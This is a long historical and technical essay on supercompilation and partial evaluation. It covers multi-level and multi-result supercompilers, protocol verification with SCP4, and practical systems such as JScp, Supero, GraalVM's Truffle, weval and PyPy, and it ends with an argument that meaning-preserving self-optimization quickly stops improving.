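This test can reject safe replacements. In the doubling example, even(double(n, 0)) takes 3n + 2 calls, while the configuration it would replace takes 3n + 3, so the replacement is safe. But one of the calls in even(double(n, 0)) comes earlier, which puts a star where the other program has none. That is probably why the prototype did not use this lemma. It used two others in succession and arrived at nearly the same short program. In a follow-up, *Towards Effective Two-Level Supercompilation* (2010), Klyuchnikov converts the marks to a standard form before comparing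 them.

### What the prototype lacked

The algorithm allows any number of levels, but the prototype had two. Its test for improvement relies on the stars of an ordinary supercompiler. If the lower supercompiler also used lemmas, it would replace some expressions with more efficient ones, and its stars would no longer be an accurate count of the original's calls.

The prototype searched for lemmas crudely, trying every expression smaller than the current configuration, shortest first, without considering how the configuration differed from the earlier one. Klyuchnikov's follow-up finds candidates faster by examining the expressions already in the tree.

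It was also unsettled whether the upper level would always terminate. Generalization ensures that ordinary supercompilation terminates, but lemmas are meant to avoid generalization. Klyuchnikov and Romanenko suggested letting each earlier configuration trigger a lemma only once and generalizing the next time. They compared this with a theorem prover by Robert Boyer and J Moore, which uses an induction hypothesis once and then discards it.

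Even so, the two examples clearly show a second level achieving something the first cannot. The gain comes from using the lower supercompiler's proofs where the upper one would otherwise lose information; the lower one does not itself become stronger. People designed the search that connects the two. Klyuchnikov and Romanenko found that distillation often gives similar results, but saw simplicity as their method's advantage, since it needs only small changes to an existing supercompiler. They built only two levels, so they could not test whether a third would add anything.

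### Many residual programs instead of one

A supercompiler often has several acceptable choices, such as which of two configurations to generalize. An ordinary supercompiler picks one option each time and returns a single program. Klyuchnikov and Romanenko also described a version that follows all the options and returns a set of programs, which strengthens the equivalence test. Suppose one expression can become program P or Q, and another can become Q or R. An ordinary supercompiler might produce P and R, which would not prove the expressions equivalent. The version that returns sets would prove it, because both sets contain Q.

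The title of their later paper, *Multi-result Supercompilation as Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level in Metasystem Transitions* (Klyuchnikov and Romanenko 2012), refers to Turchin's rule that the systems directly under a new level of control multiply. The rule fits this case because, although a programmer who wants a faster program has little use for fifty versions of it, each version gives an upper supercompiler that compares results another chance to find a proof. The fit is weak evidence that the rule is a law of evolution, because Klyuchnikov and Romanenko knew the rule and used it to guide their design.

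Multi-result supercompilation also lets users choose among the results by size or speed. Dimitur Krustev used it to keep residual programs small in *Optimizing Program Size Using Multi-result Supercompilation* (2020). He explains that the place where the whistle blows is not always the best place to generalize, so his supercompiler checks at every step whether to generalize. Where driving might duplicate code, it continues with both the usual configuration and a generalized one that avoids the duplication. If the whistle blows, it abandons that alternative and keeps the others.

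The number of results can grow exponentially. Grechanik, Klyuchnikov and Romanenko (2013), in *Staged multi-result supercompilation*, dealt with this by first building a compact description of the whole set and filtering it before writing out any individual graph. With this technique, Krustev could find the smallest and largest graphs even for a text search with too many results to list. He measured these numbers of nodes:

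| Example | Most generalization | Least generalization | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joining three lists | 12 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| text search for a fixed pattern | 203 | 39 | 38 | 1,055 |
| symmetry of equality for True and False | 16 | 17 | 16 | 30 |
| a program whose output doubles | 15 | 37 | 15 | 57 |

The graph with the least generalization is usually the one that an ordinary positive supercompiler would produce. In three of the four examples it is within one node of the smallest, so the search saves almost nothing. It makes a large difference only in the last, which Krustev chose because ordinary supercompilation handles it badly:

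```
g([], y)    = y
g(x:xs, y)  = f(g(xs, y))
f(w)        = B(w, w)
```

Given a list of three elements and an unknown z, ordinary supercompilation carries out every call and writes an expression with eight copies of z. Each further element doubles the number. The smallest graph avoids this, but its program still goes through the list when it runs, although the list was known in advance. The set also contained a graph of 17 nodes with a better program:

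```
m(w) = B(w, w)
m(m(B(z, z)))
```

This has neither the loop nor the eight copies. Krustev's search for the smallest graph missed it until he stopped counting nodes that only unfold a call, since these leave nothing in the residual program. How well a level selects among programs thus depends on its criterion, which a person had to correct here. Krustev considered the work unfinished because he had tested so few examples.

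In *Supercompilation by hypergraph transformation* (2013), Grechanik linked multi-result supercompilation with equality saturation, an optimization method that collects many equivalent versions of a program in one graph before choosing among them. Higher-level supercompilation also arises naturally in this setting.

### Checking cache coherence protocols

Lisitsa, at the University of Liverpool, and Nemytykh applied SCP4 to a practical problem, proving that a system cannot reach an unacceptable state. In the method outlined in Lisitsa (2005), the user writes a program that runs a model of the system for any number of steps and then tests whether the final state is acceptable. If the system can behave in several ways, an input string determines the choice at each step. The supercompiler treats this string as unknown, so driving covers every possible sequence of choices.

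Most of Lisitsa and Nemytykh's experiments concerned cache coherence protocols. In a computer with several processors, each processor keeps copies of parts of the main memory in its own fast store, or cache. When one processor changes its copy, other processors' copies of the same data become out of date. A coherence protocol is a set of rules that prevents processors from working with inconsistent copies. Testing such rules with three or four processors does not prove that they work with a hundred, so Lisitsa and Nemytykh left the number of processors unknown as well.

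*Verification of MESI cache coherence protocol* (Lisitsa 2005) works through one case. MESI takes its name from the four states that a cache can be in: Modified, Exclusive, Shared and Invalid. All caches start as Invalid, and four events affect them:

| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| an Invalid cache reads | it becomes Shared, and so do all Modified and Exclusive caches |
| an Exclusive cache writes | it becomes Modified |
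| a Shared cache writes | it becomes Exclusive, and all others become Invalid |
| an Invalid cache writes | it becomes Exclusive, and all others become Invalid |

After the last event, the program returns False if one cache is Modified while another is Shared, or if two are Modified. Otherwise it returns True. On a laptop of the time, SCP4 took less than a second to produce a residual program that does not contain False.

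The residual program also shows why the protocol is safe. One of its two functions handles states in which some caches are Shared and the rest Invalid, and the other handles states in which a single cache is Exclusive or Modified and the rest are Invalid. Each event either keeps the system in the same group of states or moves it to the other, and neither group allows a Modified cache to coexist with a Shared one. Folding therefore acts as an induction step in a proof, so a finite graph can cover any number of caches and events.

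SCP4 can extend a program, so the residual program may return True where the original fails, for example if the input string specifies a write by an Exclusive cache when there is none. The check is still valid because if the residual program never returns False, neither does the original.

Lisitsa (2005) reports that the method verified every protocol with an unlimited number of processors from two papers by other researchers. For Futurebus+, SCP4 took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for an earlier method on older hardware. Lisitsa and Nemytykh (2017) name ten protocols in *Verification of Programs via Intermediate Interpretation*: Synapse N+1, MSI, MOSI, MESI, MOESI, Illinois, Berkeley RISC, DEC Firefly, IEEE Futurebus+ and Xerox PARC Dragon. Researchers also used supercompilation to check cryptographic protocols, a model of multithreaded Java programs, and Petri nets, which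 model concurrent events.

Succeeding in all ten cases is a strong result for a program designed as an optimizer. But other methods had already verified these cache protocols, so the experiments showed more about supercompilation than about the hardware. The proofs also depend on whether SCP4 is correct and how faithfully the model represents the protocol.

The method has no such advantage when the number of processors is fixed. In *Finite state systems*, Lisitsa (2005) reports times of a few seconds to half a minute for three to five processors, and concedes that supercompilation could hardly compete there with model checking, which searches all the states of a system.

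### The same proofs through an interpreter

SCP4 accepts only Refal programs, so checking a model in another language requires either a new supercompiler or an interpreter written in Refal. Lisitsa and Nemytykh used an interpreter. They gave it the text of the protocol model as its known input and left the processors and events unknown.

In this way they verified the same series of protocols in both a small functional language and WHILE, a simple imperative language that Neil Jones had used for teaching. No model needed more than two supercompilations. Emanuele De Angelis and colleagues had earlier used an interpreter to verify programs in a language similar to C. Their method sometimes takes an unpredictable number of repetitions and uses separate programs to reason about numbers.

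Unlike Turchin's 1993 interpreter, the one in these experiments does not make supercompilation more powerful, because SCP4 could already verify the protocols directly. It instead lets one supercompiler serve several languages, provided the supercompiler removes the extra level of interpretation without losing the proof. Lisitsa and Nemytykh point out that each successful proof also partly verifies the interpreter, since it covers how the interpreter runs that particular model.

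### A class of problems that the method always solves

The MESI test checks whether the protocol can reach a state with at least one Modified cache and one Shared cache, or with at least two Modified caches. Only the number of caches in each state matters, so four counters can represent the protocol. The test is then a coverability problem, the problem of deciding whether a system can reach a state in which certain counters have at least given values.

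Andrei Klimov studied this problem for monotonic counter systems, in which increasing a counter never prevents an event that was possible before. The model of MESI is monotonic because each event needs at least one cache in a particular state, and additional caches do not block it. In *A simple algorithm for solving the coverability problem for monotonic counter systems*, Klimov (2011) simplified a procedure for applying a supercompiler to such systems. He had proved that, under some conditions, the procedure always ends and gives the right answer.

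The proof suggests that the success with cache protocols was not luck. Mathematicians already knew that an algorithm for the problem exists, so the proof's contribution was to show that a general program transformer can supply one. The guarantee covers Klimov's procedure but not every run of SCP4, and it cannot extend to all programs, for the same reason that no perfect optimizer can exist.

Klimov, Klyuchnikov and Romanenko (2012) applied multi-result supercompilation to counter systems to find the best of several versions of the analysis. They greatly reduced the search by building facts about counter systems into the supercompiler.

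### When False remains

If False remains in the residual program, the property may be false, or the supercompiler may have lost the information it needed. It lost information in the doubling example, where the result is always even but ordinary supercompilation still leaves False in the program. A failed proof therefore does not establish whether the system is safe. Showing that it is unsafe requires finding an input that leads to False. Lisitsa and Nemytykh did this for faulty protocols by using a supercompiler interactively to follow branches that end in False.

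Success can depend on how the user phrases the question. Lisitsa and Nemytykh (2015), in *Finite Countermodel Based Verification for Program Transformation*, give an example with Fibonacci words. The first two are b and a, and each later one joins the two before it:

```
b,  a,  ba,  aba,  baaba,  ...
```

No word in the series contains bb. The first version of the test looks for bb only at the end of a word or across the boundary between one word and the next. SCP4 proves that this test never finds bb, which implies that bb never occurs. The second, more natural version looks for bb anywhere in a word, and SCP4 fails to prove the same property with it. The same thing happens with aaa.

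The program Mace4 solved both harder versions. Given logical formulas that describe how the words arise, it searches for a small finite structure in which all the formulas are true but no word contains the forbidden letters. Such a structure proves that the letters cannot occur. Mace4 found one with 5 elements for bb and one with 11 for aaa.

Supercompilation can in turn succeed where finite structures are not enough. Lisitsa and Nemytykh give a program that builds two strings of equal but unlimited length and could return an answer only if the lengths differed. SCP4 removes every exit from the program's loop, which proves that the program never returns anything. Since each method can prove things that the other cannot, Lisitsa and Nemytykh connected Mace4 to SCP4 so that the supercompiler could call it to rule out branches, within a time limit set by the user.

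## What reached working software, 1998 to 2026

Supercompilers have mostly improved or verified short programs that researchers wrote in Refal or another small language. To be useful to ordinary programmers, a supercompiler has to accept a language they already use. In 1998 Andrei Klimov, Arkady Klimov and Artem Shvorin began work on a supercompiler for Java. They developed the first version at Supercompilers, LLC, a startup that Turchin had founded with Yuri Mostovoy. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made ambitious predictions about the Java supercompiler.

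### A supercompiler for Java

JScp, as its developers called it, reads Java source files and writes new ones, which an ordinary Java compiler can then process. Klimov (2012), in *Towards application of supercompilation and metacomputation to high performance computing*, demonstrates it on a small interpreter for arithmetic. The sample program builds a tree of objects for the assignment

x = 0.5 * (x + a/x)

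and has the interpreter execute it several times, starting from x = 1. This is Newton's method for square roots. If a is 2, x becomes 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142. In every round the interpreter visits the seven nodes of the expression, determines what each one stands for, and looks up the variables.

JScp received the tree, but neither a nor the number of rounds. With simpler names, its residual program is

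```
values[0] = a
values[1] = 1
repeat for each round:
    x = values[1]
    values[1] = 0.5 * (x + a/x)
return values[1]
```

The tree and all the calls to the interpreter are gone. JScp has carried out the first Futamura projection on a Java program. The array in which the interpreter stored its variables is the one trace of it that remains. A programmer would have used an ordinary variable for x, and the program never reads `values[0]` after setting it.

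Other choices affect the result much more, and Klimov left them to the user. Suppose that a test leads to either A or B, and that D follows in both cases:

```
if (C) A else B
D
```

JScp can merge the two branches of a test before the code that follows them, which keeps the program short but loses what the test established about the data. It can also copy that code into each branch and specialize each copy using what is known there. If a program has ten such tests in a row and JScp copies the rest of the program each time, the code after the last test appears 1,024 times. With loops, someone has to choose between driving further and generalizing, and Klimov warns that the time to construct the residual program can grow exponentially.

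Users steered JScp with an advice file and various options. In his 2022 talk, Klimov said that good results took a lot of this manual control. The residual programs were surprisingly readable, but users found it difficult to see how JScp had produced them and which parts of the original they corresponded to, which made it hard to give better advice.

Bad advice could waste time but not make the program wrong, as Turchin had intended. Users still had to understand supercompilation well enough to predict where a copy would help. The published results come mainly from demonstration problems, so they don't show how much a commercial Java program would have gained.

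### Supercompilers for Haskell

Java programs often overwrite variables and the contents of objects, and a program transformer has to track every change. According to Klimov, Ershov's group in Novosibirsk got stuck on this problem when it tried to build a specializer for Modula-2. Haskell avoids most of the problem because its functions don't normally change existing data. Haskell also has a mature optimizing compiler, the Glasgow Haskell Compiler (GHC), which gave supercompilers a high standard to beat.

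Neil Mitchell developed Supero, a Haskell supercompiler, during his doctorate. Supero optimizes a program and passes the result to GHC, which compiles it to machine code. Mitchell (2007), in *supero faster than ghc*, describes the difficulty of going beyond small examples. Even a tiny benchmark could bring in nearly a megabyte of library code, and debugging could mean reading 100,000 lines of transformed Haskell.

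Three months later Mitchell compared GHC with several versions of Supero on twelve small programs. The table gives some of the running times from *nofib benchmarks* (Mitchell 2007), scaled so that the fastest time for each program is 1.00. "General" and "none" are his labels for two of the versions.

| Program | GHC alone | Supero, "general" | Supero, "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| integrate | 2.19 | 1.00 | 8.79 |
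| primes | 1.76 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| x2n1 | 1.71 | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| wheel-sieve1 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 5.33 |
| bernouilli | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.18 |

The "general" version was faster than GHC on nine of the twelve programs, equal on one and slower on two. On average, its programs ran about 1.24 times as fast as GHC's (geometric mean). That is a real gain over a good compiler, but small next to the fortyfold speedup Turchin obtained by removing an interpreter. A compiler like GHC has already removed much of the waste that a supercompiler would find.

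The two versions of Supero differ by more than the average gain. Compiled with one version, "integrate" ran more than twice as fast as it did with GHC, and with the other it ran four times slower than with GHC. A poor strategy can easily make an optimizer slow programs down.

Mitchell later redesigned the method. In *rethinking supercompilation* (2010), the post announcing his paper on the new design, he advised readers not to download or use the current version of the software and said he would not support it. The paper still influenced Max Bolingbroke and Simon Peyton Jones, one of GHC's main developers. After seeing Mitchell's results, they took up the idea and, in *Supercompilation by evaluation* (2010), rebuilt the algorithm around an explicit evaluator for Haskell programs.

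Haskell computes a value only when something needs it, and then at most once. Copying an unfinished calculation could make it run more than once, so Bolingbroke and Peyton Jones's supercompiler checks for duplicated work. These checks also prevent some useful transformations. To allow some of them, the supercompiler tries to finish calculations in advance, because copying a finished value duplicates no work.

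Bolingbroke's doctoral thesis, *Call-by-need supercompilation*, reports the results of building this supercompiler into GHC as an optional stage. On a set of standard benchmarks, the supercompiler improved running times by 42 percent on average and reduced memory allocation by 34 percent.

The size of the output remained a problem. Every configuration that survives as a function adds code, and a supercompiler may pursue a branch for a long time before the whistle blows and leave many functions that are barely more efficient than the originals. In *Improving supercompilation*, Bolingbroke and Peyton Jones reduced output size partly through aggressive rollback, which discards recent work when the whistle blows. They also simplified expressions before driving them and found a better way to generalize calculations with machine integers. In 2020, Krustev still described the size of supercompiled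 programs as very unpredictable, which is why he turned to multi-result supercompilation.

### Truffle

The first Futamura projection reached everyday use through GraalVM, an Oracle system that runs programs in Java and many other languages. To add a language, a developer writes an interpreter for it in Java using the Truffle framework. GraalVM then produces compiled code by partially evaluating that interpreter. Würthinger, Wimmer and colleagues wrote in *Practical Partial Evaluation for High-Performance Dynamic Language Runtimes* (2017) that they knew of no earlier high-performance language implementation that worked this way, although Futamura had described the approach 46 years before.

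They argue that a straightforward partial evaluator would fail on languages such as JavaScript, where `a + b` may add two numbers or join two strings. If either operand is an object, the operation may also call conversion functions that can do almost anything. The program text doesn't determine which case will occur. Including code for every case at every plus sign would make the compiled program far too large, while calling a general addition routine would keep it small but slow.

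Truffle solves this by letting the interpreter run first and record what happens. Negation is one of the examples in the paper. Nearly every value that a program negates is a number, but the interpreter has to handle everything else too:

```
negate(v):
    if v is a number, return -v
    otherwise:
        set objectSeen to true
        apply the general rule to v
```

Every minus sign in the user's program has an `objectSeen` of its own, which starts as false. When the partial evaluator compiles a function, it treats the current value as a constant. As long as it is false, the compiled code is

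```
if v is a number, return -v
otherwise, go back to the interpreter
```

The compiled code omits the general rule, so the rest of the function can rely on the result being a number. If v is ever something else, GraalVM discards the compiled code and continues in the interpreter, which sets `objectSeen` to true. The next time GraalVM compiles the function, it includes the general rule.

Checking some facts at every step would be too slow. For example, a Ruby program may redefine addition at any time, but hardly any program does. Truffle therefore compiles additions on the assumption that addition has not been redefined, and keeps a list of the code that depends on this assumption. If a program does redefine addition, Truffle invalidates all the code on the list.

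Truffle specializes an interpreter to a program and its behaviour so far. Futamura had worried about specializers that spend time on branches no actual run would take, and Truffle avoids this by leaving out branches that no run has taken yet. The compiled code therefore isn't equivalent to the original program by itself. It needs the interpreter for the cases it omits, whereas the output of Turchin's supercompiler can replace the original program completely.

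The interpreter's developer guides the partial evaluator. Annotations in the Java code mark which fields it may treat as constant, where it should stop, and when execution should return to the interpreter. The developer must also ensure that each operation changes its recorded state only a finite number of times. Otherwise GraalVM could compile and discard the same function forever. Würthinger and colleagues admit that such faults are hard to find, and supply a higher-level notation that rules them out.

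On their benchmarks, the JavaScript implementation ran at 0.83 times the speed of V8, which Google had optimized for JavaScript alone. The Ruby implementation was 3.8 times as fast as JRuby, and the R implementation was 5 times as fast as GNU R. The JavaScript result is the most impressive of the three, because one general compiler came close to the speed of an engine that had received years of specialized work.

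Oracle has since made these languages more central to GraalVM. In September 2025, the company decided to detach GraalVM from the Java release cycle and concentrate on other languages, including its versions of Python and JavaScript (Waters, 2025, *Oracle Shifts GraalVM Focus Away from Java*). GraalVM's release notes of November 24, 2026 list changes to both, to Truffle itself, and to GraalWasm, which runs WebAssembly, a portable low-level code to which many languages can be compiled.

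### The second projection, by hand

Partial evaluation takes time while the user's program is running, so GraalVM applies it only to functions that run often. For this reason, *Practical second Futamura projection* (2019) proposed using the second projection in GraalVM.

*Partial-Evaluation Templates* (Huemer, Prokopec and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to GraalVM's partial evaluator. WebAssembly programs use the same kinds of simple instructions many times, and the evaluator had repeated the same transformations for each occurrence. The paper adds a binding-time analysis that prepares a template for each kind of instruction in advance, with gaps for the values that vary. GraalVM then fills the gaps at run time. This reduced partial evaluation time by up to 36 percent and the time a program needs to reach full speed by up to 17 percent. Once programs reached full speed, they ran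 as fast as before.

The templates are small generating extensions. The group produced them with a handwritten generator, so no specializer processed its own text here.

### Turning an existing interpreter into a compiler

Truffle requires a new interpreter written in Java in a particular style. Many languages already have an interpreter in C or C++ that people have tested for decades, and rewriting it would introduce new errors. *Partial Evaluation, Whole-Program Compilation* (Fallin and Bernstein, 2025) presents weval, a partial evaluator that works on such interpreters with almost no changes to them. Weval compiles the user's program ahead of time, so it also suits platforms that forbid generating code at run time.

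The main obstacle is the loop at the heart of the interpreter. Take a program of three instructions:

```
0: ADD
1: SUB
2: GOTO 0
```

The interpreter keeps the number of the current instruction in a variable, pc. An ordinary optimizing compiler looks for variables that always have the same value at a given point in the code. At the top of the interpreter's loop, pc can be 0, 1 or 2, so the compiler treats it as unknown. The compiler then can't determine which instruction comes next, so specializing the interpreter just produces a copy of the original.

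An annotation in the loop, `update_context(pc)`, makes weval analyze the loop separately for each value of pc. Weval makes one copy of the loop body for pc = 0, containing only the code for ADD, and another for pc = 1, containing only the code for SUB. The GOTO leads back to pc = 0, which already has a copy, so weval adds a jump to that copy. The resulting loop adds and subtracts and no longer contains the instruction numbers.

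Weval makes a new copy only when a value named in the annotation changes, whereas Futamura's 1971 algorithm made one whenever any known value changed. If any other known value differs between two visits, weval treats it as unknown. In effect, the interpreter's author uses the annotation to tell weval where to generalize. If the annotation is left out, weval simply returns the original interpreter.

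A second annotation deals with conditional jumps, after which pc has one of two values. It makes weval write a test into the compiled program and continue with a known pc on each side. Others let weval keep the interpreter's registers in ordinary local variables instead of memory, which makes a great difference. Fallin and Bernstein measured this with a toy interpreter of ten instructions, running a program that adds up the whole numbers to 100 million:

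| How the program runs | Time relative to C |
|---|---|
| equivalent program in C | 1.00 |
| interpreter, compiled to native code | 8.01 |
| interpreter, compiled to WebAssembly | 12.69 |
| the same, after weval | 4.53 |
| the same, with registers in local variables | 1.01 |

The result in the last row is within about one percent of Jones optimality. However, Fallin and Bernstein stopped the C compiler from replacing the whole loop with the formula n(n + 1)/2, as it normally would, so that there would be a loop to measure. Removing an interpreter does not produce that kind of simplification.

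Weval's largest test used SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser. Inside WebAssembly, SpiderMonkey can use only its interpreters, because its compilers cannot generate code there. After weval was applied to the engine, a standard set of benchmarks ran 2.17 times as fast on average, with a largest speedup of 2.93 times. The patch to support weval added 1,045 lines to the engine. With the standard interpreter for Lua, a smaller language, a few simple benchmarks ran 1.84 times as fast after changes to about 200 lines.

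SpiderMonkey's own simplest compiler achieves a similar speedup of 2.09 times on an ordinary processor. Its best compiler then speeds programs up by a further factor of 3.86, using type information collected while the program runs. Weval finishes before the program starts, so it doesn't have this information. For operations that depend on types, SpiderMonkey selects a short piece of code while the program runs. Fallin and Bernstein collected 2,320 of these pieces by running SpiderMonkey's test suite, and compiled them in advance too.

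The benchmarks contain 337,000 lines of JavaScript. Compiling them took 350 seconds of processor time, or 44 seconds on a machine with 12 cores, and the engine grew from 8 to 52 megabytes. This growth comes from compiling every function once, including those that seldom run, and not from the exponential growth that Klimov described, where each test can double the code after it. In most cases weval passes over the interpreted program only once.

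StarlingMonkey, a JavaScript system for WebAssembly platforms, includes weval. *Meta-compilation of Baseline JIT Compilers with Druid* (2025) presents a tool that translates the part of an interpreter that handles each instruction into the corresponding part of a compiler, without using a partial evaluator. *Retargeting an Abstract Interpreter for a New Language by Partial Evaluation* (2025) extends the first projection to program analyzers. If an interpreter for language B is written in language A, specializing an analyzer for A to that interpreter yields an analyzer for B.

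### PyPy translates itself

PyPy, a fast implementation of Python, also derives its compiler from an interpreter, but by meta-tracing. This method starts from a run of the interpreter, whereas partial evaluation starts from the interpreter's text. PyPy records the operations the interpreter performs while executing a loop in the user's program. If the loop runs often enough, PyPy compiles the recorded path and adds checks that return to the interpreter when a later run takes another path. Work on the method continues, as in *Exposing Call-Shared Stacks to a Meta-Tracing JIT Compiler* (2026).

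PyPy's developers write its interpreter in a restricted form of Python, and a large Python program, the translation toolchain, turns it into an executable. The toolchain can therefore run on PyPy itself. For years this was slower than running it on CPython, the standard implementation, because the toolchain used a feature of Python that switched off some of PyPy's most important optimizations. Two of the developers fixed the problem in 2010. PyPy's *A snake which bites its tail* gives the times before and after the switch:

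| Translation | On CPython | On PyPy | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, without some modules | 2,234 s | 1,183 s | 1.89 |
| 64-bit, all modules | 4,613 s | 2,408 s | 1.92 |

The 64-bit translation needed 2.3 gigabytes of memory on CPython and 8.3 on PyPy, partly because PyPy never released the machine code it had generated. The 32-bit version had to leave out some modules because the translation ran out of memory when it was 99 percent complete.

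Of the systems in practical use, PyPy comes closest to a program that speeds up its own production. Translating PyPy took about half as long when the toolchain ran on PyPy itself, which gave its developers more time to try out changes. But the toolchain translates the same source text either way, so the PyPy it produces should be no faster than before, and using it for the next translation would save no more time. The same limit applied to a supercompiler that processes its own text.

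### Mazeppa

New supercompilers are still appearing. Hirrolot released Mazeppa in July 2024, intending it as a stage in compilers for functional languages that evaluate arguments before calls. Its design responds to several complaints about older systems. According to *package mazeppa*, its description in the OCaml package collection, users can manually control which functions are unfolded, and Mazeppa reports every decision it makes.

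According to the list of changes in *package mazeppa* (2025), several early releases sped up the test for homeomorphic embedding, and others prevented specializations that would not have improved the program. Mazeppa has been able to output C code since September 2024 and to call C functions since October 2025. Version 0.7.0 followed on November 22, 2025.

A practical tool needs these additions, but there is little sign yet of practical use. Hirrolot's *mazeppaversion Documentation* lists no other OCaml package that depends on version 0.6.0. On December 4, 2025, the code was still changing and, according to Ecosyste.ms, 461 people had starred the project on GitHub, though people can star a project without using it.

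### Klimov's explanation

In 2022, Klimov argued that these methods had stayed in the laboratory because the task was harder than Turchin, Ershov and the other founders had imagined. He gave three reasons: the running time of supercompilation grows quickly, there is no "most optimized program" to aim at, and the machine has no information about what the user wants to achieve.

The evidence on transformation time mostly supports him. Programmers can predict roughly how long weval will take on a program twice as long, but they can't do so for JScp because of its exponential choices. Slowness alone doesn't keep a method out of use, though. Partial evaluation in GraalVM is also slow, and Oracle made it acceptable by reserving it for functions that run often.

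I find the lack of a most optimized program less convincing as an explanation, since ordinary compilers have no such target either and are widely used. It matters more for a transformer that has to decide how far to go. Removing an interpreter has a recognizable end point, which Fallin and Bernstein define as code with no interpreter loop, no choice between instructions, and every value from the instruction text filled in. JScp and Supero had no comparable test for whether another copy or another round of driving would be excessive.

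Klimov considered the most important of the three problems to be that the machine has no description of the goal. Users know what they need, but specifying it is practically impossible. Truffle and weval left this problem unsolved and still rely on people for guidance, but they make the effort more worthwhile. JScp needed advice for each program, while the annotations in a JavaScript interpreter serve every JavaScript program it runs. Klimov could name three commercial uses of specializers: GraalVM, the compiler for the scientific language Julia, and AnyDSL, a framework for specialized languages. He noted that all three relied on manual annotations or a suitable programming style.

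He therefore recommended tools that let a person make the decisions while the computer guarantees equivalence, built into the editors programmers already use. As an example, he showed JaSpe, a partial evaluator for Java by Igor Adamovich that works inside the Eclipse editor. He expected partial evaluation with binding-time analysis to reach wide use before supercompilation, because users can see in advance which parts of a program it will execute. The GraalVM templates of 2026 are a first step in that direction, though they help people who build language implementations, not the programmers he had in mind.

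Klimov was more hopeful about the burst of new program analyses and transformations that Turchin had predicted. In his view, this large transition "is already happening and accelerating", and he pointed to model checkers, SAT solvers, proof assistants and many kinds of program generators.

These tools have multiplied, but it is doubtful that a new level of control caused the growth. Model checkers and SAT solvers did not come out of compiler generators, and Klimov himself described the border between metacomputation and simpler program analysis as rough and subjective. Because that border can move, almost any growth in software tools would confirm the prediction.

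The rule does fairly well in the narrower test that Truffle offers. One partial evaluator now serves interpreters for JavaScript, Python, Ruby, R and WebAssembly, and each new language makes improvements to the partial evaluator more valuable. Turchin expected the level beneath a new control to behave this way. However, this growth has taken place under the first projection. Fallin and Bernstein mention the second as a possible way to make weval fast enough to use while a program runs, but consider its feasibility unclear.

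## What the record says about self-improving software, 1986 to 2026

Turchin expected supercompilers to do more than speed up programs. In 1986 he called supercompilation the "creation of algorithms", reasoning that algorithm design, despite occasional bursts of creativity, mostly consists of applying general methods. People could write these methods as programs, and a supercompiler could specialize them to particular problems, as in his subtraction example. He blamed the poor results of automatic algorithm design on the lack of good supercompilers.

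His group's supercompiler could already solve small problems in this way. Turchin gave it a program that tests whether

11011110 + x = 100010100

in binary numbers, or 222 + x = 276 in decimal. The residual program returned true for 110110, which is 54, and for nothing else. The supercompiler had only the definitions of addition and equality to work with.

Turchin also sketched an expert system that could both learn and answer quickly. Its long-term memory would hold knowledge that a supercompiler had already turned into fast procedures. Its short-term memory would hold whatever the system had learned since then, which a slower general interpreter would apply. When nobody was asking questions, in periods he called "sleep", the system would supercompile its recent knowledge and move it into long-term memory. He saw this as a step towards a "computer individual".

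Suppose this system receives a new rule from outside at noon, interprets it during the afternoon, and compiles it overnight. The next morning it answers questions faster, but its answers are the same as they would have been the previous afternoon, because it has learned nothing since it received the rule.

*Profile of Valentin Turchin* (Goertzel 2000) went much further, describing Supercompilers, LLC as working on programs that make other programs dozens of times more efficient "and even rewrite themselves". Goertzel expected the Java supercompiler to reach the market in 2001 and to run Java programs at 100 times their then-current speed. Because Java was becoming the standard language of the Internet, he also expected it to make the Net "100 times smarter" on the same hardware and hasten a metasystem transition to an Internet "supermind".

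A large speedup was plausible where a supercompiler could remove an interpreter, but the published results for JScp show no hundredfold gain on ordinary Java programs.

Goertzel's step from "faster" to "smarter" is also doubtful. A program that runs 100 times as fast but computes the same function gives the same answers. It can do better only if it uses the time it saves, and even then the benefit may be small. For example, if a game program considers ten possible moves at every turn, looking one turn further ahead takes ten times as much work, so a hundredfold speedup lets it look two turns further.

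### Why self-optimization stops

A program transformer that preserves meaning gains very little from rewriting itself, for the same reason as a supercompiler, although Goertzel mentioned programs that rewrite themselves as though this would add to the effect. If such a transformer s turns its own text into a faster program t, then t returns the same output as s for every program, so given the text of s it returns t again.

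Suppose that s takes 100 seconds to process its own text, and that t is twice as fast:

| Round | Program that runs | Text it receives | Output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | s | t | 100 seconds |
| 2 | t | s | t | 50 seconds |
| 3 | t | s | t | 50 seconds |

Someone who uses t to optimize a database program benefits in the same limited way. If s took an hour, t might take half an hour, but both produce the same optimized database program. PyPy's translation of itself brought this kind of gain.

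If s missed some improvements the first time, giving t its own text instead of the text of s might produce a third program that is faster than t. This could go on for several rounds. But all these programs compute the same function, so none of them optimizes a database program any better than s did. Their own speed can't improve forever either, because the number of steps they take on any given input is a whole number, which can decrease only finitely many times.

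The argument assumes that the transformer preserves meaning and that its output depends only on the text it receives. The argument holds regardless of how clever the transformer is. Similarly, even a very poor specializer can yield a compiler generator that reproduces its own text.

### When another round helps

The second assumption does not hold when the search has a time limit. Suppose an optimizer searches for improvements for one hour and outputs the best program it has found. A faster copy searches further in the same hour, so it may find improvements that the original missed.

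Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, considered this case in November 2008, when he made the argument above about optimizing compilers. He supposed that an hour's work at the original speed makes the optimizer 20 percent faster, and that the gain is proportional to the work done. The second version does 1.2 times as much work, so the gain rises to 24 percent. It then rises to 24.8 percent and approaches a limit of 25 percent.

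His example is a case of a simple formula. If one unit of work yields a gain g, the final speed v, relative to the original, satisfies

v = 1 + gv, so v = 1 / (1 − g).

With g = 0.2, v is 1.25. With g = 0.5 it is 2, and with g = 0.9 it is 10. If g is 1 or more, there is no limit. Assuming proportional gains is generous, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, because an optimizer usually finds the easy improvements first. A time limit thus allows repeated self-improvement, but in most cases the improvement would still stop.

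Changing levels can also make another round useful, as it did in the three rounds Turchin worked out with an interpreter. It is not yet known whether more interpreters would help, and few programs benefit from the higher levels of Hamilton's hierarchy.

The other way to make progress is to change the supercompiler's rules. If someone adds the associative law, the new version can improve programs that the old one could not. It computes a different function from the old one, so the same argument applies again, and self-application can make the new version faster once.

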